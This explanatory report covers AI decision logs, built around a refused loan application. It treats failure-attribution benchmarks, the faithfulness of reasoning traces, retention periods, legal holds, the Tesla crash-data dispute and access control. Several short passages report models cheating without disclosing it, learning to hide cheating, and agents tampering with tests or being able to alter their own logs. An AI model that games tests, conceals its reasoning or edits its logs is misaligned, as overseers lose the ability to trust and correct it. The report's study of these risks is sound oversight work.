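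The lender's investigators could disagree in the same way. The document agent introduced the wrong income when it failed to open payslip_1.pdf, but the refusal wasn't final until officer 14 confirmed it 84 minutes later. An engineer who wants to fix the agent will focus on the unopened file, while a manager who wants to fix the review will focus on the officer. A fuller log helps both, but it can't establish which counts as "the cause".

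### How well people and models find the faulty step

Most investigators, or language models working for them, will judge which step went wrong by reading the log rather than replaying the run. Researchers have built benchmarks for this task, in which a model reads the record of a failed run and must name the agent and step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first widely used dataset for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. It contains failures from 127 systems, each made up of several language-model agents. The paper's best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and its best method for identifying the step was right in only 14.2%.

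Results have improved a lot since then. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how a mistake spreads from one step to the next, then ask a model which correction would have prevented the failure. They found the exact step in 50.0% of the benchmark's shorter runs and 32.8% of its longer ones, or about 45% overall. Luo, Ling and Fang (November 2026), in *CoLFA*, reached 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash and 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models in *CoLFA* also received the correct answer to the task, which makes the step easier to find, so the two methods may be about equally good.

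Mistakes are still much harder to locate in longer runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps in *LongRCA Bench*. The run typically continued for another 48 steps after the mistake. Their method found the exact step in 24.1% of cases, and Luo and colleagues got 23.6% with a different model.

The correct answers in these benchmarks are uncertain. Who&When defines the decisive step as one that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, but *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators judged this by reading logs, without rerunning anything. For LongRCA, 22 graduate students marked the failures, and two students working on the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. So a model that misses the official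 answer may have chosen a step that a careful person would also have chosen.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the two meanings of "cause". Under LongRCA's rules, the responsible step is the earliest uncorrected mistake, which at the lender would be the agent's. Under the rules of TraceElephant, a benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), responsibility falls on a later checker if catching the mistake was that checker's job. At the lender, the responsible step would then be the officer's review.

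### Thin and full logs compared

Chen and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether fuller logs help. They recorded 220 failures in full, then hid parts of the record from the model looking for the fault. The metadata in these records includes the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design.

| What the model could use | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
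| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, with the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

This is good evidence that fuller logs help. The full record raised the success rate for finding the step by more than three-quarters, and inputs helped more than metadata. OpenTelemetry's default records leave out both inputs and outputs, so they would probably do worse than the logs in the first row.

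Even with the full record, the model was wrong about the step in 70% of cases. Being able to rerun steps raised its accuracy by only three percentage points, or about seven of the 220 failures. When the model didn't know the correct answer to the task, the gain was half that. These results suggest that replay is a smaller improvement than Mahale's levels imply. They don't show that it is useless, because the model reran only the steps it already suspected and may have missed the right one from the start.

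More text can also make a log harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues gave the same model either the complete text of every step or a selection made by tracing the result back through the agents that contributed to it. On Who&When, the model found the right step in 39.1% of cases with the complete text and 46.7% with the selection. On LongRCA, the figures were 19.3% and 23.6%, and the complete text used more than twice as many tokens.

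This gives data-protection advocates only a weak argument for recording less, because the method selects steps after the failure, from a complete record. It does so by following handovers between agents and tracing figures that reappear in later steps. The lender couldn't have known on 9 December 2025 which steps someone would want to select. But it could have recorded which earlier output each step used, so that the selection wouldn't depend on matching numbers and names.

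### Why planted errors look so easy

One result seems to contradict all of this. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple program that looks for telltale words and word fragments. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the failures in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but in 27.1% of TraceElephant's.

*ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built from successful runs by planting an error at one step and keeping only the runs that then failed. This identifies the cause of failure much more firmly than a person's reading of a log, because the planted error is known to have changed the outcome. The runs are also short, with about six records each compared with 27 in TraceElephant, which explains part of the gap.

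The planted errors also leave marks that are unrelated to what caused the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the benchmark's agent systems. A classifier that read each step's reasoning in isolation identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the planted error, so always choosing the last step with any reasoning would have been correct in 310 of 311 runs.

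Models trained on that system's answers learned the shortcut. They scored between 99.7% and 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error. GPT-4.1, which was not trained on those answers, started at 58.8% and lost only about four points.

Another benchmark mixes planted and natural errors. A classifier given only the text of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Scores on planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well an investigator would do with a real complaint.

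### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Suppose the document agent's reasoning trace for Moreau's application read "only one payslip, so the income is 2,150 euros". An investigator would find the trace useful, but it might not be faithful, meaning that it might not reflect what produced the answer.

When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from their logs, the scores of three models searching for the planted error fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. GPT-4.1's score fell from 58.8% to about 15%. But the benchmark's creators had planted each error through an extra instruction to the agent, so it isn't surprising that the agent's reasoning at that step contained signs of it. The experiment shows that investigators rely on traces, but it doesn't establish whether they should.

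To test faithfulness, researchers need evidence of what influenced the model that doesn't come from its trace. One way to get it is to ask a question twice, once with a hint about the answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. When Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%.

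At rates like these, the absence of an influence from the trace is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that something improper, such as an applicant's nationality, influenced an answer. If the model leaves out 75% of such influences, a trace that doesn't mention it lowers that chance only to about 43%.

These models are old, and newer ones may disclose more. But the models in AISI's tests also often cheated without mentioning it, and OpenAI's model learned to do the same when it was penalized for revealing its cheating. A trace that reports a mistake is therefore more informative than one that reports none, though the report can also be wrong.

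The lender can partly check a trace against the rest of the log. A trace that mentions one payslip is consistent with a tool log showing that the agent opened one, but a trace that describes comparing both is not. Where replay is possible, the lender can also edit the trace, for example by changing "one payslip" to "two payslips from different jobs", then let the model continue from there and see whether the agent now looks for the other file. If the answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace probably had little effect on it. The lender should keep traces if it can protect them, but it shouldn't accept one as an explanation without such a check.

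### A trial that could settle the question

The existing tests mostly measure how well language models read logs from research systems, but the lender needs to know whether its own investigators would reach better conclusions with a fuller log. The most convincing test would be a trial on a live system in which the organisers plant faults, so that they know the right answers.

*TRACE* (2026) provides a good model for such a fault. Its test system includes an agent that pays invoices by following written instructions. The researchers raised one limit in those instructions from $25,000 to $50,000 and then submitted an invoice for $45,000. The agent sent the invoice through the standard process instead of to the procurement department, and ignored two later warnings. For each fault, the researchers recorded the altered text, the correct value, the request that would trigger the failure and the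 expected effects on later steps.

The lender could do the same with its document agent's instructions, for example by changing "add up the income from all current jobs" to "use the most recent payslip". It would use applications from invented people, so that no real applicant was harmed. It would run each application with and without the fault, using the same random keys, and keep only the cases in which the decision changed. Like Xu and Gao, it should also check that a simple word classifier can't find the faulty step from that step's text alone.

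Investigators who didn't know about the faults would then receive one of three things at random: a thin log with the prediction record and a few derived features, such as the number of files opened; the full log; or the full log with the ability to replay. Some cases should have an ordinary refusal and no planted fault, because a longer log also contains more steps that look suspicious. The organisers would have to choose which meaning of "cause" to use beforehand, then measure how often investigators found the right step, how often they blamed a step that wasn't the cause, and how long they took.

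If thin logs led to the right step in 17% of cases and full logs in 30%, as in TraceElephant, the trial would need only about 165 investigations with each kind of log to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a three-point gain from replay would take several thousand.

Mahale has published a detailed plan for a related experiment but hasn't run it, because no live, regulated system was available. The experiment would test whether the steps that tracing tools make prominent, such as those that take longest or produce the most text, are the ones that replay shows to matter. Janssen's planned expert panels would also compare different logs, but on legal questions.

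The result of the lender's trial would matter most for the payslips. If investigators did as well with two file counts as with the full text, the lender would have little reason to keep the text. If they did much better with replay, the lender would have to start storing random keys immediately, because it can't add them to old decisions later.

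## How long should logs be kept?

Even a complete log can't help anyone investigate a complaint if the lender has already deleted it. Moreau complained after eleven months, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. A lender that kept its logs only that long would have deleted Moreau's before the complaint arrived.

### Six months for the log, ten years for the documentation

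Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces in full, applies to providers, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, applies to deployers. Both require a company to keep the logs under its control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. A lender whose customers usually complained after a year would have trouble defending six months as appropriate. The duty covers only logs the company controls, so it doesn't oblige the lender to obtain whatever the document agent's supplier has stored.

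Both articles have two exceptions. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can change the period. Financial firms must keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires them to keep. Neither article gives a number of years for those documents, so the lender has to find the rule that covers each record.

Technical documentation, which includes the test logs and signed test reports from before launch, must be kept much longer. Article 18, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep it available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Financial firms again keep it with their other regulated documents. None of these duties apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

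An obvious objection to these periods is that logs can be deleted long before the documentation. If the periods had applied when the lender put credit-score 3.2 into service on 1 December 2025, a regulator could still read in 2035 how the model performed on test cases, but the lender could have deleted the record of Moreau's case in June 2026. Without the original run to compare against, Mahale's replay method can't measure the effect of any step. Article 18 also has each member state decide how the documentation stays available if the provider goes bankrupt, while Article 19 has no such provision for logs.

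It is a little misleading to say that the ten-year period is twenty times as long as the six-month one, because the ten years run from the system's launch and the six months presumably run from each log entry. When a system makes a decision nine years after launch, its documentation has to be kept for only one more year.

Data-protection advocates reasonably reply that the documentation describes a system, while the log describes people, nearly all of whom will never complain. At 50,000 applications a year, ten years of logs would cover 500,000 applications. Under the storage-limitation principle, the lender needs a purpose for keeping each of those records that long, other than matching the retention period for the documentation.

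This reply is a good argument against keeping the whole log for ten years. It doesn't justify deleting everything after six months, because answering complaints is a legitimate purpose for keeping records and complaints arrive later than that. Setting separate retention periods for different parts of the log would resolve much of the lender's dispute.

### What other rules require

Other rules contain very different periods:

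| Who | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU providers and deployers, from December 2027 for credit scoring | Logs of high-risk AI systems | At least 6 months |
| EU providers, from the same date | Technical documentation | 10 years after launch |
| US federal agencies | Security logs | 1 year, searchable for the first 6 months |
| US federal agencies | AI records of short-term value | Until no longer needed, generally under 180 days |
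| US broker-dealers | Business communications | 3 years |
| US broker-dealers | Ledgers and customer account records | 6 years |
| California employers | Data from automated employment decisions | 4 years |

**Federal security logs.** The one-year period comes from the Office of Management and Budget's May 2026 memorandum, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility to Defend Against*. It covers agencies' computer systems whether or not they use AI. The rule it replaced required 30 months, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*, a summary by the software company Elastic. The Office of Management and Budget says it cut the period because storing huge logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The memorandum isn't entirely consistent about the new period. Its baseline requires six months of searchable logs, but its scale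 for measuring progress accepts three months at "Advanced", the highest level that agencies have a deadline to reach.

**Federal AI records.** Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, a prompt, an output or an audit trail becomes a federal record because of what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision or circulating it to colleagues. An employee's private log of their own prompts is probably a personal file, which can be deleted without an approved schedule. An audit trail becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation, but the agency may delete the trail before it knows there is anything to investigate.

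The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) lets agencies destroy short-lived records once they no longer need them, but it excludes anything needed as evidence of decision-making. An agency that refused a loan could therefore delete an unused draft quickly, but would have to keep the record of the refusal for the period that applies to loan files.

**Broker-dealers.** Firms that trade securities must keep records for the periods listed in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, and the records must be easy to reach for the first two years. In July 2026, a panel of lawyers and compliance executives agreed that US securities regulators had no retention rule specific to AI and that the existing rules apply whether a person or an AI system did the work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial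 Services Firms* (2026). An email that a model drafts for a client would then have to be kept for three years.

It is harder to say whether firms must keep the prompt behind the email. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, describes firms storing prompts and outputs and tracking the model version. Archive Intel, a vendor's blog, correctly notes that FINRA presents this as something firms "may want to consider", not as a recordkeeping requirement.

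**Employment in California.** The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) extended the state's retention period for employment records from two years to four and added automated-decision data to the records that must be kept. This data includes a decision's inputs, its result, and any data used to build or customise the system for a particular employer. The state approved the rules in June 2025, effective 1 October, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025).

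The AI Act also classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so the Californian period for the same CV-ranking tool is eight times the EU minimum of six months. Four years is roughly how long Californians have to bring a claim. They generally have three years to complain to the state, and another year to sue after it gives them permission.

Rules for developers of the largest models mostly concern documents about a model, and few mention logs of its use. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers that publish redacted safety documents to keep the unredacted information for five years. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to keeping their model documentation for ten years after launch.

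The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required developers to keep test results for as long as they deployed a model and for five years afterwards, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The governor signed it that December on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June wording shows what legislators wanted more reliably than what developers must do. Counting the retention period from the model's retirement is still a good idea, because people can find faults in a model for as long as they use it.

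**AI companies' retention periods.** OpenAI usually keeps API content for 30 days, which is at the short end of the range. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would keep consumers' new conversations for up to five years if they allowed it to train on them, and for 30 days if they didn't. The difference is due entirely to the use of the data for training. A lender that relied on a supplier with a 30-day log would have lost the supplier's copy of Moreau's payslip on 8 January 2026.

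### Choosing a period from the delay

A retention period should be long enough for most faults to come to light while the record still exists. To choose one, the lender needs to know how long that takes. Suppose half of all faults surface within h months of the decision, and half of the rest in each further h months. The share that is still hidden after t months is then:

0.5^(t / h)

If half surface within four months, the share still hidden after six is 0.5^1.5, or 35%. If half surface within twelve months, it is 0.5^0.5, or 71%. Both delays are invented, but they show how much depends on this one number. The same formula gives the share of faults that would surface in time under longer periods:

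| Retention period | Applications in the log | In time, if half surface within 4 months | In time, if half surface within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25,000 | 65% | 29% |
| 1 year | 50,000 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 years | 100,000 | 98% | 75% |
| 4 years | 200,000 | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 500,000 | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Each extra year of retention catches fewer additional faults but adds the same number of applications to the log. With the slower delay, going from six months to two years raises the share of faults caught by 46 percentage points and adds 75,000 applications. Going from four years to ten raises it by about six points and adds 300,000 applications. To catch 95% of faults, the lender would need to keep logs for 17 months with the faster delay and 52 months with the slower one.

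The formula assumes that hidden faults keep surfacing at a steady rate, which is probably too optimistic because some faults are much harder to notice than others. Suppose 40% of faults are conspicuous and half of those surface within a month, while half of the remaining 60% take over a year. Half of all faults would still surface within four months, as in the faster case, but 15% would remain hidden after two years, compared with under 2% in the table. The lender therefore needs to know how long the slowest faults take to surface, as well as the typical ones.

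Engineers also have a reason to keep logs for more than six months, because they can't fully check calibration on three-year loans until the final outcomes are known three years later. For this check they need only a pseudonym, the confidence and the model version from the log, but deleting those fields after six months would make the check impossible for most loans.

### What is known about real delays

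The best figures on how long problems go unnoticed are for security breaches, and they differ widely. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in 2025 that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 typically went unnoticed for 11 days. IBM's 2025 survey of breached companies found that they took an average of 181 days to identify a breach.

The two companies studied different incidents, and a median is less sensitive than an average to a few very long cases. Some of Mandiant's cases also involve ransomware, where the attackers reveal themselves to demand payment. A company that set its retention period by the 11-day median would lose evidence from intrusions that took longer to detect, where the intruders had the most time to do damage.

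Legal deadlines for discrimination claims set the maximum delay before a claim, not the usual one. They can also be longer than the retention period. US lenders must generally keep a consumer's credit application, and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, but an applicant who suspects discrimination has up to five years to sue.

Deadlines also don't help someone who never suspects that they were treated unfairly. An applicant sees their own refusal but not the approvals of similar people, so unfair treatment of a group may stay hidden until a journalist, regulator or researcher compares many cases.

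There are only scattered examples of how long AI failures take to be discovered, and the delays range from weeks to years. Users noticed the Claude routing bug of August 2025 within weeks. The Dutch tax authority began using a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checks in 2013, but the country's data-protection authority did not find until 2020 that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. Neither case is typical. Millions of people used Claude every day and could compare its answers with the previous week's, whereas a parent under investigation could not see how a model had scored other parents. Loan refusals seem closer to the Dutch case.

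### Storage is rarely the obstacle

A large company that makes a million automated decisions a day and logs 20 kilobytes for each would produce 20 gigabytes of logs a day, or about 3.7 terabytes in six months and 73 terabytes in ten years. At $20 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, storing ten years of logs would cost around $1,500 a month. A backup would double this, and searching the logs would cost extra, but a company of that size could afford it.

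The lender's log is tiny by comparison. At 20 kilobytes each, 50,000 applications a year add up to 10 gigabytes in a decade. If each applicant also sends a megabyte of scanned payslips, the total is about half a terabyte. An inexpensive drive can hold that much, so cost doesn't justify deleting Moreau's record after six months. Federal agencies did have a storage problem, because their security logs cover activity across whole networks, and most of it is routine.

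### Different periods for different parts

Tiered retention means keeping some records longer than others, or moving older ones to cheaper, slower storage. The Office of Management and Budget distinguishes searchable logs, which are ready to use at once, from retrievable logs, which need some preparation first, such as being moved out of an archive. Monitoring engineers need searchable logs because they look for problems every day. Retrievable logs are good enough for a complaint, since Moreau can wait a day while the lender fetches a file.

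Moving a payslip to an archive saves money but does little for privacy, because the archive still identifies the applicant. To reduce the risk to applicants, the lender has to delete the most revealing parts sooner. It might choose these periods:

| Record | Searchable | In the archive until | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short record of the decision: figures used, versions, files received and opened, officer's review | 1 year | 4 years | Delete it and keep only monthly totals |
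| Payslips and other documents | 6 months | 2 years | Keep a keyed hash until year 4 |
| Full text of the agent's run | 6 months | 1 year | Delete it |

With these periods, if an applicant complained in the third year, the lender would no longer have the payslips. The short record would still show that the agent received two files and opened one, and the applicant could prove the missing income if they had kept the original PDFs. The four-year period is based on the slower invented delay, at which 94% of faults surface in time, so better data could easily change it.

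Suppose a company makes a million decisions a day and each short record takes up half a kilobyte. Keeping the short records for ten years and everything else for six months would take 5.4 terabytes, compared with 73 terabytes for keeping everything for ten years.

Tiered retention can also make log entries less useful. The lender's original entry for application 20817 refers to the input but contains no figures, so once the input expires, the entry is of little use for the rest of its four years. The lender should copy the figures that mattered into the short record at the time of the decision.

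Sometimes a company can keep the means of recreating a record instead of the record itself. US broker-dealers must keep their reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for eighteen months, or be able to produce them promptly on request. According to the eCFR, a firm that has since changed its software may run the old data through the new system, but must explain each change that affected the report. If that is impossible, it must produce the parameters it used at the time. This works for a report that software calculates from stored data by fixed rules, but it would be risky for the document agent's output, which the lender may be unable to reproduce.

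### Legal holds

A legal hold is an order or duty to keep records that a company would otherwise delete, because of a dispute or an investigation. In practice, each record needs a deletion date and a field that can override it:

```
20817 | created 2025-12-09 | payslips: delete 2027-12-09 | hold: none
20817 | created 2025-12-09 | payslips: delete 2027-12-09 | hold: complaint 118, from 2026-11-09
```

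The deletion software skips any record with an active hold. When the dispute ends, someone has to lift the hold, or the record will stay in the archive indefinitely.

Because a hold takes over once someone complains, the ordinary retention period only has to cover the time until the complaint, not the months or years it takes to resolve. This is a strong argument against keeping all logs for a very long time. But a hold can't recover logs the lender has already deleted, and it has to reach suppliers too. If a supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and the lender's lawyers take six weeks to send the hold, everything the supplier logged before the complaint will already be gone.

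California's employment rules contain a well-designed hold on deleting records. Once an employer knows of a complaint, it must keep all relevant records, including automated-decision data, until the deadline for suing has passed and every proceeding and appeal is over. The California Civil Rights Council extends the hold to the records of everyone else who applied for the same position at that site, because an investigator needs them to see whether the employer treated similar people differently. The hold is still far narrower than the order that made OpenAI preserve the deleted chats of people who had nothing to do with its dispute.

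For Moreau's complaint, the lender could keep the records of other applicants with more than one payslip. If the agent made the same mistake with them, the lender may owe them a new decision too.

### Training episodes and evaluation runs

The lender's evaluation runs are the easiest records to keep for a long time because they are small and, if the lender tests its document agent on invented payslips, contain no personal data. They can also become more useful with age, as CAISI found when it searched old runs for cheating that nobody had looked for at the time. Ten years is a reasonable period for the complete runs, including outputs, because they support the test results in the technical documentation. If the lender tests on real payslips, it should either replace the names and employers first or keep the runs for a much shorter time.

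Training episodes for a language model are bulkier. Engineers can delete the expert records after each update, but they should keep the text, tokens, probabilities and rewards at least until the model is retired, because bad behavior learned in training may not be discovered until the model is in use. After that, keeping a random sample and every episode they flagged would probably be enough.

For episodes about real customers, the retention period should start when the episode ends, and pseudonyms should replace names while the account is open. The episode for account 5112 lasted fourteen months. If the lender had deleted each step after six months, only steps 9 to 14 would have remained when the customer closed the account. The log would have lost the decision that set the first limit, and a new policy could not have learned from what followed it. An account can stay open for decades, so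 the lender would also need to limit how long it keeps these records, perhaps by splitting long accounts into yearly episodes and deleting the oldest.

US federal agencies may instead be barred from deleting data. The National Archives guidance lists copies of agency records used to train AI as likely federal records. According to *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, an analysis by the software vendor Qflow, no general schedule currently lets agencies dispose of data they manage separately just for training AI. Each agency needs its own approved schedule before it can destroy such data, however sensitive it is.

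### Moreau's complaint at eleven months

The record of application 20817 would have expired on very different dates under these periods:

```
2025-12-09  lender refuses the application
2026-01-08  30-day supplier log expires
2026-06-09  six-month minimum ends
2026-11-09  Moreau complains
2026-12-09  one-year period would end
2028-01-09  25-month US credit rule would end
2029-12-09  four-year Californian period would end
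2035-12-09  ten-year period would end
```

Most of these periods don't bind this lender, because it lends in euros and its refusal predates the AI Act's logging duties. If it had kept logs for six months, the evidence would have been deleted five months before Moreau complained. Keeping them for one year would have left thirty days after the complaint to place a hold, which is enough if the person who opens the complaint knows how to do it.

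The complaint also concerns people other than Moreau. Suppose the agent has misread the payslips of 2% of applicants since December 2025, or about 1,000 people a year. By November 2026 it would have affected around 920. A lender with a six-month log could find the latest 500 but couldn't identify the other 420, most of whom wouldn't know that anything had gone wrong. Those 420 are a stronger reason to keep the short record for several years than Moreau's own case, because Moreau at least has a payslip to show.

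### The data that would settle it

Nobody can choose between one year and four on good evidence until companies publish how long their faults take to surface. They could do this with a few dates for each fault:

```
fault             agent reads only one of two payslips
first affected    2025-12-09
first noticed     2026-11-09 (complaint)
confirmed         2026-11-20
records missing   none
```

A company that deletes its logs early can't reliably use its own complaints to judge how long logs should be kept. Suppose half of all faults take more than twelve months to surface. A lender that keeps records for six months can confirm only the 29% that surface in that time, and half of those will surface within 2.7 months. The lender would conclude that faults surface quickly and that six months is long enough. The last line of the record above helps correct this by also counting complaints that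 the lender could no longer investigate.

Complaints also don't reveal faults that nobody notices. To estimate how common those are, the lender could keep a random 1% of its complete files for longer, under pseudonyms and with strict limits on access, and recheck them every year with better tools. That would be 500 applications a year. If the agent misread 2% of them, the sample would contain about ten mistakes, and the lender could see how many had led to a complaint. Ten is too few for a precise estimate, but a regulator that combined the results from fifty lenders would have about 500 mistakes to examine.

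How long to keep the short record of each decision depends on how long it takes for 95% of faults to surface. If that takes 17 months, two years would be ample. If it takes 52 months, even California's four years would be slightly too short.

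## Who should hold, read and be able to change the logs?

Keeping a record for four years helps Moreau only if the lender can find it and will produce it. The lender is the obvious choice to hold the log, because nearly every event in it happens on the lender's systems and the lender's engineers use it every day. But the record of application 20817 also shows that the lender's agent skipped a payslip and that its officer hardly looked at the case, so the lender has a reason not to produce it. Without the record, Moreau can only suspect that something went wrong.

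This can happen even if the lender destroys nothing, because a company that would rather not find a record may stop looking sooner than its opponent would.

### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

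The dispute over the log concerned a "snapshot", a package of data showing what the car's cameras and software had detected before the crash. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), the car's computer normally compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla. Tesla then unpacks it, spreads the files across its servers and indexes them under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip.

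```
2019-04  crash; car sends snapshot to Tesla
2019-06  police take the car's computers to a Tesla service centre
2023-05  plaintiffs start asking for the crash data
2024-05  Tesla tells the court it has nothing more to produce
2024-08  plaintiffs obtain the computers from the police
2024-10  plaintiffs' experts recover the snapshot
2025-04  judge orders Tesla to pay the costs of the search
2025-08  jury finds Tesla partly liable
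```

Tesla searched its servers and found front-camera video and some diagnostic logs, but neither identifier led to a snapshot. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one. The inference was weak because a failed search shows only that the index has no matching entry.

Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* reports that the plaintiffs hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Within minutes he found data that the car had marked for deletion but not yet overwritten, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla had proposed switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected because that can start a software update and destroy the remaining data.

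The computer may already have been exposed to that risk in 2019, when a Tesla technician examined the parts for the police. He testified that he never powered on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence that contradicted it.

Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot all along. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but hadn't deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence, and made it pay the plaintiffs' costs. Nobody seems to have established what happened on Tesla's servers. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reported that a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved.

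Tesla considered the snapshot helpful to its case. It shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. The car was travelling at 62 mph, so the first detection came a little under two seconds before impact. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car should have warned him.

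The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) called the data dispute irrelevant to whether the car was defective. It complained that the jury had heard about the dispute at length before the judge ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages too. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and three states' attorneys general filed a brief on its side in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

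We cannot know how much the missing data affected the verdict. One of the plaintiffs' experts, who was not a neutral observer, told the press that the jury had punished a cover-up. If she was right, Tesla would have been much better off if someone else had kept a copy that it could find. The Florida Highway Patrol accidentally kept one by storing the car's computers for five years, though it could not read the snapshot.

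### Separate rights to write, read and delete

Access control could have answered the question that Tesla's engineers couldn't, namely who deleted or moved the data. The basic rule is that no person or program should have every right over a log. The lender might divide the rights like this:

| Who | Add entries | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document agent and scoring model | Only through a separate recorder | No | No |
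| Monitoring engineers | No | Figures under pseudonyms | No |
| Complaints staff | Notes on their own cases | One case at a time, with a reason | No |
| Deletion software | A note of each deletion | Dates and holds | Expired records without a hold |

Nobody listed in the table can edit an entry. If officer 14 enters the wrong reason for a refusal, the correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one.

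The document agent's log needs extra protection because the agent can run tools. An agent that can write files can change a log stored as an ordinary file on the same machine, and agents have already tampered with tests to get better scores. A separate recorder should sit between the agent and its tools, copy everything they exchange and write the log entries. The agent then has no password or file permission that would let it alter the log.

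The lender also needs a log of who read the log:

```
2026-11-10 09:12 | complaints 3 | read 20817       | reason: complaint 118 | allowed
2026-11-10 09:40 | engineer 7   | export payslips  | reason: none          | refused
2026-11-10 11:05 | admin 2      | delete 20817     | reason: storage       | refused (hold)
```

The second and third lines matter as much as the first, because an investigator can also learn a lot from a failed attempt. A different team or an outside company should keep this access log, since an administrator who can delete a payslip could probably also delete the line recording the deletion.

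These controls protect the logs from curious or careless colleagues, but they are much weaker if the lender's management wants a record deleted, because management appoints the administrators.

### What authorities can demand

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a national authority can ask the provider of a high-risk system for documents showing that the system complies, and for access to its automatic logs. The authority has to give reasons, and the provider only has to give access to logs it controls. This duty and the logging duty in Article 12 both start in December 2027 for credit scoring.

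Article 74 covers market surveillance, which means checking systems already on sale or in use. For a lender, the authority is normally its financial supervisor. Providers must give the authority full access, remotely if appropriate, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its work. It can see the source code only if that is necessary to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the lender doesn't yet have to write the documentation that its supervisor has a right to see.

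The paragraph on data and documentation doesn't mention logs, which leaves a possible gap if the lender buys its scoring model from a vendor and keeps the logs itself. The vendor is then the provider but doesn't control the logs, while the lender, as deployer, has a general duty to cooperate with authorities. Article 21 would be little help to a supervisor, who could probably still get the logs under wider EU market-surveillance or financial law.

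Neither article gives Moreau anything directly. Moreau can complain to the authority, which may decide to look at the log. But the authority must protect confidential information, so it can't simply pass the log on to Moreau. It also sees only what the lender produces. If the lender says, as Tesla did, that a search found nothing, the authority needs some other way to check.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

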